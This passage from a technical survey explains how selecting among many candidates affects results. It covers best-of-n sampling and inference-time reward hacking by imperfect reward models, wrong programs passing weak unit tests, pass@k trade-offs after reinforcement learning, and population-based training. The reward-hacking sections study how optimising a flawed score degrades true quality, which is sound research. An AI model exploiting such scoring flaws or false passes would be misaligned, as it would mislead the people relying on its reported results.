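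The decline occurs because the very highest scores in this example usually belong to incorrect answers. An answer's chance of being correct peaks at 79% at a score of −2.2, then falls to 48% at −0.7 and 15% at 0. About one incorrect answer in 2,800 scores above 0, compared with one correct answer in 32,000. Scores above 0 are too rare to matter in a pool of eight, but a pool of 10,000 nearly always contains some. Several proposed corrections therefore stop sampling early, select less strictly by score or mark down doubtful scores.

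These figures are only illustrative, because the means and variances are calculated across a set of questions, while the selector chooses among answers to one question. Reward scores for different questions have no common zero, so pooling them can add variance that doesn't affect which answer is selected.

### What happened with real reward models

To test the theory, Yano and colleagues used an existing collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-and-language-model pairs. The problems came from school and competition mathematics, formal proof and programming contests. Six reward models scored the answers. For each n, the researchers drew n answers from the 10,000, checked whether the highest-scoring one was correct, and repeated this 1,000 times.

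Correct answers scored higher on average in 89% of instances, which suggests that the reward models were generally useful. In 71% of instances, correct answers scored higher on average but the scores of incorrect answers varied more, so the normal model predicts that accuracy will eventually decline in most instances as the number of answers grows. Yet accuracy over all instances was higher with 8,192 answers than with 32 for each of the four reward models below.

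| Reward model | All instances, n = 32 | All instances, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

The discrepancy may arise partly because the predicted decline often occurs only beyond 8,192 answers. If the difference in means is five times the difference in standard deviations, the top scores cross only after about 2 million draws from each group.

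Skew probably matters too, because most of the score distributions have a long lower tail, so the incorrect answers' extra variance overstates how likely they are to get the top score. In the RAMO example, however, the correct answers' scores are about as skewed as the incorrect ones', so the normal approximation overestimates both groups' top scores, and the real crossover could come earlier or later than calculated. The general theory still holds because it depends only on which group has the heavier upper tail. But the 71% figure is the share of instances that meet a condition on means and variances, not the share in which accuracy fell.

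The columns for hacking cases also need caution. Yano and colleagues describe these as the datasets "where reward hacking occurs", which suggests that they picked them out using the results. If so, a decline in this subset is partly due to how it was selected, just as students chosen for failing the final exam will show a drop in marks.

The timing of the fall fits this suspicion. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy in the subset was 16.3% at 256 answers, 10.3% at 4,096 and 3.7% at 8,192, so more than half of the fall came in the last doubling. At 8,192, the selector is drawing from a pool of only 10,000 answers, so the same few top scorers win most of the trials. A single overrated wrong answer can then bring accuracy on its problem close to zero. The subset shows that severe declines occur, but it is weak evidence about how common they are or how fast they usually happen.

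### When is a decline inevitable?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for conditions under which selecting from more answers must eventually do harm. They rank a model's possible answers by reward score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the winner's percentile has density nu^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the average true value of answers at percentile u, the winner's expected true value is the average of r(u) under this density.

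Their theorem says that this expected value either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. It assumes that

- no two answers have the same reward score;
- true value has a lower and an upper limit;
- stronger selection shifts probability towards higher percentiles in a smooth and consistent way, as best-of-n does.

As a corollary, if true value rises with the percentile at the bottom of the ranking and falls with it at the very top, the expected true value rises to a single peak and then declines as the number of candidates grows.

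For example, let r(u) = u − u^50. True value then rises with the score over the lower 92% of the ranking and falls over the top 8%. With n answers, the winner's expected true value is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 50). This is 0.48 for a single random answer, peaks at 0.75 with seven answers, returns to 0.48 with 50, and drops to 0.09 with 500. A reward model that orders most answers perfectly can therefore do worse than random choice when the pool is large.

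As stated, though, the theorem is too strong. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its percentile is between 0.5 and 0.8 or between 0.99 and 0.999, and 0 otherwise. These values have limits, as the theorem requires, but the expected true value changes direction three times as the number of candidates grows.

| Answers, n | 1 | 3 | 16 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

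The proof fails because it applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The theorem does hold if r(u) has a single hump. In that case r(u) crosses any level at most twice, and the same result, properly applied, shows that the winner's expected true value also crosses that level at most twice. The normal model of Yano and colleagues meets the single-hump condition whenever incorrect answers have the wider spread. In the RAMO example, the chance of being correct has its one hump at a score of −2.2, so accuracy can have only one peak.

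The corollary also has a gap, because n cannot be less than 1. If the hump is near the bottom of the ranking, true value still rises at first, but a single random answer is already past the peak, and every increase in n makes the winner worse. Two answers are better than one only if true value and percentile are positively correlated. Even so, if true value falls with the score at the very top of the ranking, enlarging the pool will eventually make the winner worse.

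A reward model can be imperfect without having this defect. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so selection never does any harm. Whether decline is inevitable therefore depends on how the model orders the answers it scores highest, which ordinary accuracy tests on pairs of answers hardly measure.

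Khalaf and colleagues illustrated this with a reward model that agreed with true value except among its highest scores, where they made higher scores mean lower true value. True value peaked and then fell even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. They also trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, and in some runs they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Some of these models produced the same rise and fall.

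### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and check the outputs. The program passes or fails instead of getting a graded score. Developers often keep generating programs until one passes, but wrong programs sometimes pass too, and generating more programs doesn't filter them out.

Suppose a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, a wrong program that passes 5% of the time, and a program that fails the rest of the time. Two thirds of the programs that pass are correct. After enough attempts the model will almost certainly have a passing program, but the chance that it is correct will still be two thirds. In general, if t is the chance of a correct program and f the chance of a wrong one that passes, the chance of returning a correct program within n attempts is

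t/(t + f) × (1 − (1 − t − f)^n).

When tests only pass or fail, accuracy rises towards a ceiling of t/(t + f) as the pool grows and never falls, because the tests cannot rank one passing program above another. With a graded score, accuracy can fall, because a pool of 10,000 may contain a wrong answer that outscores all the correct ones.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has an extended version with many more hidden tests. They used the original tests to choose programs and the extended ones to check whether those programs were correct. In one exercise, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One wrong program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

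Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For several models, programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no amount of repetition would let those models catch up with GPT-4o.

The share of false passes also grew with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the last, because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a model might write a correct program 90% of the time and a false pass 1% of the time on an easy task, but a correct program 1% of the time and a false pass 4% of the time on a hard one. With one attempt at each, nearly all the passing programs come from the easy task, and about 5% of them are wrong. With up to 100 attempts at each, the hard task nearly always yields a passing program too, and about 40% of the passing programs are wrong.

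In this example the share of tasks with a correct program still rises, from 46% to 59%, so extra attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does no more harm than having none. Stroebl and colleagues also considered cases where a wrong program does more harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1 and a false pass a negative value, then used 200 programs per task to calculate the best limit on attempts. When a false pass had a value of −4, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, and with a large enough penalty it was zero.

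When the cost was low, the best limit varied widely between models. False passes increased steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for this. Most false passes came from a subset of exercises with poor tests. The experiments used 2024 models on simple tasks with human-written tests, so the measured rates may not apply to current models or to tests that models write for themselves. The ceiling does not depend on those details, and stricter tests raise it by reducing f, which more attempts cannot do.

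## When is a more variable model the better choice?

Suppose one model always produces work worth 0.6, while another produces work worth 1 with probability 0.1 and worthless work otherwise. A user who runs each model once gets 0.6 from the steady model and 0.1 on average from the variable one. If the user runs each model n times and picks the best result with a perfect checker, the steady model still gives 0.6, but the variable one gives 1 − 0.9^n on average.

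| Attempts, n | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Variable model | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The more variable model overtakes the other at nine attempts, so the better choice depends on how many attempts the user will make. Comparing single attempts is not enough to decide between them.

### What pass@k measures

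Researchers measure the value of repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. On a single problem this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the model with the higher success rate p scores higher at every k. But over a set of problems, the model that scores higher at k = 1 can score lower at larger k.

For example, suppose model A always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. A's pass@k is 40% for every k. B's starts at 10%, passes A's at five attempts and reaches practically 100% at a hundred.

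B benefits from run-to-run variation on the same problem. The gain from a second attempt equals the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. This gain is 0 for A and 0.09 for B. Differences in success rate between problems reduce the gain from repeated attempts. If two models have the same pass@1, the one with more uneven success rates has the lower pass@k for every k above 1.

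The standard estimate of pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. They generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed the unit tests, and calculated the chance that a random subset of k programs contains at least one that passed. This is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 passes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Substituting the observed pass rate of 0.2 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives only 67%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

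### Sampling temperature

Users can make a language model's output more or less variable without retraining the model, by changing the sampling temperature. The model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 99% and 1%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that differences between sampled programs range from a renamed variable to a different algorithm.

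In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature depends on the number of attempts. A Codex model with 679 million parameters did best at 0.2 when given one attempt (pass@1) and at 0.8 when given a hundred (pass@100). At the higher temperature, a single program is more likely to be wrong, but a hundred programs differ more from one another, so at least one is more likely to be right.

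More recent data show the same trade-off, and also that randomness helps only while each attempt keeps a reasonable chance of success. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) tested LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. At the lowest temperature, pass@1 and pass@5 were both 45.7%, as expected if all five attempts are identical. As the temperature rose, pass@5 climbed to 59.6% while pass@1 fell to 40.2%. At the highest temperature, pass@5 dropped to 13.7% and pass@1 to 4.3%.

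### Base models against their trained versions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This usually raises pass@1 substantially.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128.

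In one experiment they followed Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training and tested it on 821 competition problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

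Training makes a model's outputs more uniform, but this does not seem to fully explain the reversal. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, because a model can guess a short numerical answer. For 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the base model solved, at least one of its solutions was sound.

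They concluded that this kind of training makes existing solutions easier to find but does not add new ones. But their results include exceptions to the reversal. On the same 821 problems, three other training algorithms matched or slightly outperformed the base model at k = 256, and the best scored 69.7%.

### How many of the reversals are real?

Yang (2026) notes in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts. If one curve falls below another at fifty successive values of k, those are therefore not fifty independent pieces of evidence. Yang's test confirms a crossover only if the trained model is reliably ahead at some small k and reliably behind at a larger one, after adjusting for having looked at every k.

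Yang applied the test to nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one crossover passed, by a narrow margin, and none passed after a correction for testing nine models.

The limit on answer length also affected the comparison. Unfinished answers count as wrong, and at 8,000 tokens one base model ran out of space in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for a trained version called DeepScaleR. On the same 1,000 problems, no crossover appeared at 8,000 tokens, an unconfirmed one appeared at 16,000, and a confirmed one appeared at 32,000. In this case, the short limit had hidden a real crossover by cutting off more of the base model's answers.

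With the 32,000-token limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters had confirmed crossovers, which began between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two models with 7 billion parameters had none. Yang also trained four models with GRPO from one small base model and tested them on 3,000 problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. The effect therefore occurs in some models but not all, and many published curves are too noisy to establish it.

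### Why rare solutions disappear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers one explanation of how training on small groups of answers can make a model lose rare solutions. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time. All eight answers then get the same reward, so none is above the group's average and the problem provides no training signal. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the network, and the rare solution may disappear before training has reinforced it.

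Zhou's remedy first draws eight answers to each problem from the base model. If none is correct, training keeps the model close to the base model on that problem instead of applying GRPO. On a set of competition problems, ordinary GRPO scored 14.9 points above the base model with one attempt and 0.8 points below it with 256. The modified version scored higher than both at every number of attempts measured.

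Yang's data suggest that the losses are more concentrated than this account implies. The base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while one trained model solved the first 105 times and the second never. Training improved average success on hard problems, but the trained model did worse at large k because it repeated one wrong answer on 2–3% of previously solvable problems. Such losses hardly affect pass@1. If the chance of solving a problem drops from 1% to 0.01%, its pass@1 falls by about one percentage point, but its pass@256 falls from 92% to 2.5%.

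*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives conditions under which a loss is unavoidable. In Liu's model, training only changes how often the system uses each of a fixed set of strategies. Suppose strategy A solves 80% of problems, strategy B solves the other 20%, and the base model uses A 60% of the time. Its pass@1 is 56%. If training raises the use of A to 99%, pass@1 rises to 79%, but pass@3 falls from 91% to 81%.

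Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems, any gain in pass@1 makes at least one problem harder. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems, the base model must eventually overtake the trained model as k grows. If a more successful strategy can also solve them, the pass@k curves need not cross. The paper's subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", is therefore broader than its theorems. Liu's analysis assumes that training can't produce a new strategy, so it can't show whether training ever does.

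### Can training add new solutions?

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the losses from training hide its gains. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For large k this is negligible unless p is close to zero, so a small increase in p helps only on problems the model rarely solves. A problem that it solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it can make the model's outputs more uniform and erase rare solutions to other problems.

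They tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. A substantial number became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of these gains may be luck, since a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

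Stopping training early also limits the loss in pass@256. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues then developed a method that gives most of the training to problems with no observed success. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, it matched the base model's pass@256 of 78.5%, but its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. Its largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, was only three problems out of thirty.

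New solutions can also come from another model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base model at every k they tested. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of training. In each round, they showed a model a teacher's solutions to just 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

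### Training for the best of n

The methods above try to protect rare successes. Another approach trains the model directly for the score of the best of n answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning values an answer by how far its score exceeds the average. For best-of-n, the corresponding value is

E[max(r, M)] − V,

where r is the answer's score, M is the highest score among n − 1 other answers, and V is the expected highest score among n answers. This is the expected change in the final result if one of the n answers has the score r. With standard normal scores and n = 100, an answer scoring 4 is worth about +1.5. An average answer and a terrible one are both worth about −0.004, because neither is likely to win. Training for the best of n thus has almost no reason to avoid terrible answers.

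For n = 128, the best-of-n weight described earlier, nF(r)^(n−1), is 36 at the 99th percentile and 0.0002 at the 90th. Nearly all the learning should therefore come from the top few per cent of outputs, but if a training run samples 64 answers per prompt, those answers will often include none from the top 1%. Sampling hundreds of answers for every training prompt would solve this but usually takes too much compute.

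Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, estimate the missing part of the tail with a method called Tail-Extrapolated Advantage, or TEA. Like the prediction method with which Li and colleagues forecast the best of many answers from a few, it assumes that the upper tail of the scores is normal. For each prompt, TEA

1. draws m answers, usually 64, and scores them with a reward model;
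2. takes the top quarter and calculates its lowest score r₀, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ;
3. estimates the expected best of N answers as μ + cσ, where c is about 2.7 for N = 128;
4. gives each answer in the top quarter the weight (r − r₀) + (c/2σ)((r − μ)² − (r₀ − μ)²), and all others zero;
5. replaces negative weights with zero and subtracts the group's average weight.

The squared term makes the weight grow quickly with the score. An answer at the top quarter's mean gets no weight. If the tail is exactly normal, an answer two standard deviations above that mean gets about four times the weight of an answer one standard deviation above it.

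In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, to follow instructions. They then drew 256 answers to each of 250 new prompts. The table gives the average reward score of the best of n answers.

| Training method | n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 128 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewards not rescaled | −1.13 | 8.40 | 12.15 | 13.27 |
| GRPO, rewards rescaled for each prompt | 0.45 | 9.28 | 13.12 | 14.21 |
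| Weights from *Compute Aligned Training* | −0.80 | 8.76 | 12.48 | 13.48 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 9.88 | 13.72 | 14.75 |

TEA had the highest score at every n, including n = 1, so it improved the best answer without making the average one worse. At n = 128, it led the first version of GRPO by 1.57 points. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which requires no model of the tail, accounts for 0.98 of those points.

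In this experiment, TEA led the first version of GRPO by about as much on single answers as on the best of 256, which suggests that the whole distribution of scores had moved up. With a larger model, Qwen3-4B, the lead was 0.8 points on single answers and 3.5 on the best of 256, as one would expect if training also widened the upper part of the distribution.

With only 16 training answers per prompt, TEA still beat GRPO by 0.87 points on the best of 512. Training for a larger N did not help. With 64 answers per prompt, TEA's lead on the best of 512 was 1.52 points when the formula used N = 128, but 0.46 when it used N = 512. The formula relies more on the estimated spread when N is larger, and in this setting that estimate comes from just 16 scores.

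The same reward model trained the system, picked the best answers and graded them, so part of the gain could be scoring error. To check this, Li and colleagues had a different language model compare the selected answers. At n = 128, it preferred TEA's answer to that of the first GRPO version on 152 of 250 prompts. Against GRPO with rescaled rewards, TEA won 136 to 114, a margin that could easily be chance. There is therefore moderate evidence that TEA improves real quality, but weak evidence that extrapolating the tail works better than simple rescaling. The method also doesn't yet cover pass-or-fail rewards, which have no normal tail.

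### When seeking variance pays

In the opening example, the variable model relied on a perfect checker. If the checker also accepts a fraction a of the worthless work, the earlier ceiling for imperfect tests, t/(t + f), becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9a). This exceeds the steady model's 0.6 only if a is below about 7.4%, so if the checker wrongly accepts one failure in ten, the steady model is the better choice, however many attempts the user makes.

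The Codex results show that the gain from sampling many programs depends heavily on how the final one is chosen. A version of Codex further trained on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each. With 100 programs per problem, using the unit tests to choose raised this to 77.5%. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token, as assigned by the model itself, raised it to only 44.5%, about a sixth of the gain, even though the variation between programs was the same.

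The user must also lose little from each failure. The variable model fails nine times on average before it succeeds. If each failure reduces the return by c and the user keeps trying until one attempt works, the expected return is 1 − 9c, which exceeds 0.6 only if c is below about 0.044. Here c includes computing time, checking and any harm the failed attempt does, even if the score doesn't record it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues ran untested programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or malicious program could not damage the host computer or reach the network. An agent that sends emails or moves money can't discard its failed attempts in this way.

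Finally, a more variable model is the better choice only if selection still happens when people use it. A programmer who wants a single autocomplete suggestion gets the model's average quality, and so needs a low temperature and a high pass@1. Even users who make repeated attempts may not make enough of them. On Yang's 1,060 problems, DeepScaleR was reliably ahead of its base model for up to 10 attempts and reliably behind only from 61 attempts onward, so someone who draws eight answers and checks them is still better off with DeepScaleR.

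## Does population-based training keep skill or luck?

Population-based training replaces weak models with altered copies of strong ones while all are still learning. A copy inherits its parent's weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. Some of the parent's luck may be stored in the weights too, but some of it affected only the parent's score, so the copy does not inherit it.

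Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method, mainly as a way to tune training settings automatically. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. For agents that play games, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Start a population of agents with random weights and settings, and train them in parallel.
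2. After every 1 to 10 million steps, score each agent by its average reward over its last 10 episodes, or plays of the game.
3. If an agent is in the bottom 20%, overwrite its weights and settings with those of a random agent from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random.
5. Continue training, and at the end keep the agent with the highest score.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared this with a random search, in which the same number of agents trained with random settings and never copied one another. On four Atari games, with 80 agents, the best agent averaged 181% of human performance with copying and 147% without it. These agents are long outdated, but the experiment also showed how much population size matters. The table gives the best agent's score in Ms. Pac-Man, averaged over three repeats.

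| Agents | Random search | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,635 | 5,509 |
| 20 | 5,280 | 5,714 |
| 40 | 6,177 | 8,124 |
| 80 | 6,506 | 9,001 |

With 10 agents, copying didn't help in Ms. Pac-Man. In another game, Amidar, it gave a lower and more variable score, 1,511 ± 400 compared with 1,742 ± 174.

### Which luck do copies inherit?

An agent that wanders by chance into the right corner of a maze can learn the route to the reward. It and its copies can then repeat that route without relying on luck. Jaderberg and colleagues say their method helps in two main ways, by quickly spreading such lucky explorers and by tuning settings.

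An agent can also score well because its last 10 episodes were easy, an advantage its copies don't inherit. Among 80 equally good agents, the highest 10-episode average overstates the winner's true average by about 0.77 standard deviations of a single episode's score, which is E(80)/√10.

Copying a merely lucky agent does some harm, because each copy erases another agent. Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of a population of image generators and found that every final member descended from the same initial one. That ancestor may have been superior, but chance alone can produce the same result. If the scores of 45 members were pure noise and all of them were up for replacement in every round, a single family would take over after about 150 rounds on average, and the image generators had about 200 opportunities to copy. Small populations lose their alternatives quickly, since a takeover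 in a population of 10 would need only about 30 rounds.

Luck can also make a training setting look good. When an agent makes a lucky discovery, its learning rate spreads along with its weights, even if the learning rate had nothing to do with the discovery. A setting can also improve the score for a while and do harm later. These mistakes accumulate, since multiplying a learning rate by 0.8 ten times leaves it at about a tenth of its original value.

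### Why frequent selection favours short-term gains

Dalibard and Jaderberg, two of the inventors of population-based training, later wrote in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) that the method's decisions "are greedy and favour short-term improvements", which can lead to poor results in the long run.

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. First, lowering the learning rate often raises an agent's score quickly, because the agent refines the strategy it already has, but it also makes the agent less likely to find a better one. If selection happens too often, agents with high learning rates lose before their exploration has improved their scores. Second, repeated copying fills the population with near-identical agents, which all get stuck on the same inferior strategy. In a simulated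 task where the agent controls a humanoid body, one such strategy is running on one leg.

Their alternative divides 32 agents into four groups of eight, which select after every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. Within each group, the worst two agents become altered copies of the best two. The two agents just above the worst may be replaced by better agents from other groups, under rules that depend on the direction:

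- A fast group copies both weights and settings from a slower one, because a slow group's lead suggests that the fast group has been short-sighted.
- A slow group copies only weights from a faster one and takes the settings from its own best agent, so short-sighted settings can't spread to it.

Doulazmi and colleagues tested this on five tasks in Brax, a physics simulator, with seven random seeds. Ordinary population-based training selected among agents every million steps. The table shows the best agent's score after a billion steps as an interquartile mean, which is roughly the average of the middle half of the results.

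| Task | Single agent, default settings | Random search | Ordinary population-based training | Multiple frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 14,934 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 1,822 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 7,102 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,262 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 4,261 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

Ordinary population-based training lost to random search on four of the five tasks. On Walker2D it led 3,822 to 3,309 after 50 million steps, but it gained only 48 points over the next 950 million and finished below a single agent with default settings.

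These scores are slightly inflated because each is the best of 32 agents' scores on the same evaluations that guided selection. But each score averages 512 episodes, which limits the inflation to about 0.09 times the standard deviation of a single episode's score, and random search's scores are inflated too.

Selecting less often helped the ordinary method, but the best interval depended on the task. It was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. A larger population did not reliably help. On Humanoid, the ordinary method did worse with 64 agents than with 32.

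### Copying without tuning

To measure the effect of copying alone, Doulazmi and colleagues gave all 32 agents the same fixed default settings and copied only weights, so any differences between the agents came from chance. For comparison, they trained 32 agents with the same settings and no copying, again with seven seeds.

They published the results as curves, not a table. Ordinary copying beat separate training on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but it could also fall behind, which they attribute to the loss of diversity. The version with four frequencies improved performance significantly. Since averages over 512 episodes contain little evaluation luck, these gains probably came from lucky learning preserved in the weights. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the ordinary method did worse when it also tuned the settings, so the settings it selected were harmful in the long run.

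*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a similar comparison. The researchers trained groups of eight language models on logic puzzles with reinforcement learning. In one group, the models started with identical settings and could copy one another, but the settings never changed. The table gives accuracy on 998 test puzzles that were not used for selection. The "chosen model" is the one with the highest score on a separate validation set.

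| Starting settings | Method | Average of eight models | Chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | Separate training | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| Well tuned | Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% |
| Well tuned | Copying and altered settings | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| Poor | Separate training | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Poor | Copying only | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Poor | Copying and altered settings | 76.4% | 76.7% |

With well-tuned settings, copying raised the models' average accuracy but not the accuracy of the chosen model, so someone who needed only one model would have done just as well by training eight separately and keeping the best. With poor settings, separately trained models improved at first and then deteriorated, and copying prevented most of the damage. Part of that benefit came from letting a failing model undo its decline by copying an earlier saved version, rather than from spreading lucky discoveries.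 Each row describes a single group of eight, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained eight new models separately, using the final settings from a population. These did better than models with the original settings but worse than the population. Good final settings therefore explain only part of the method's advantage. The rest could come from inherited weights or from changing the settings during training.

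### Guarding against noisy scores

One safeguard is to copy only when the evidence is strong. Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained populations of nine agents on memory games. After 30,000 episodes, they compared each agent with another chosen at random, using the last 3,000 episodes. The agent received the other's weights only if the other was better at the 5% level on a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The agent kept its own settings, so a lucky agent's settings could not spread with its weights.

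Jaderberg and colleagues had also tried a t-test, but over only 10 episodes. If both agents' scores vary equally, a test at the 5% level requires a lead of about 0.94 standard deviations. With 3,000 episodes, a lead of 0.05 standard deviations is enough, so the test can detect much smaller real improvements. Stepleton and colleagues did not try copying without the test, so their results don't show how much the test helped. A t-test also can't prevent short-sighted selection, because a lower learning rate may really improve the current score.

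Xu and colleagues have less data for each decision because their validation set contains only 229 puzzles, which each model attempts twice. At an accuracy of 78%, chance differences between attempts could give a model's score a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points. They therefore replace a model only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by more than 5% of the best score, which is 3.9 points if the best score is 78%. The gap must also exceed the standard deviation of the population's scores. For smaller gaps, they may change the model's settings but keep its weights.

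This makes accidental copying less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the noise were as large as 1.9 points, the best and worst of eight equally good models would score about 5.5 points apart on average. The models available to copy also include up to ten earlier versions whose recorded scores match or beat the current best. Those scores stay on file throughout training, so a model with one lucky validation result can be copied repeatedly, much like a lucky elite in MAP-Elites.

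Restarts are a remedy for short-sighted selection and lost diversity. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, begin with frequent selection and double the interval between selections each time progress stalls. To avoid reacting to noise, they smooth the record of best scores. They restart if the smoothed score stops rising for several rounds, or if it has risen by less than one standard deviation over a longer period. Half of the networks then get new random weights. The others keep their weights, shrunk to a fifth of their size and mixed with noise, which preserves some of what they had learned.

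This method outperformed five earlier variants that had not been tuned to the task, on eight image-recognition and simulated-control tasks with eight networks and eight repeats. Chebykin and colleagues then gave the older variants the best of four selection intervals for each task, which took four times as much computation. The new method still beat four of them, and its difference from the fifth was not statistically significant. In an earlier comparison, *To be greedy, or not to be* (2025), the same researchers found that no existing variant was consistently best.

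### Does the method favour erratic agents?

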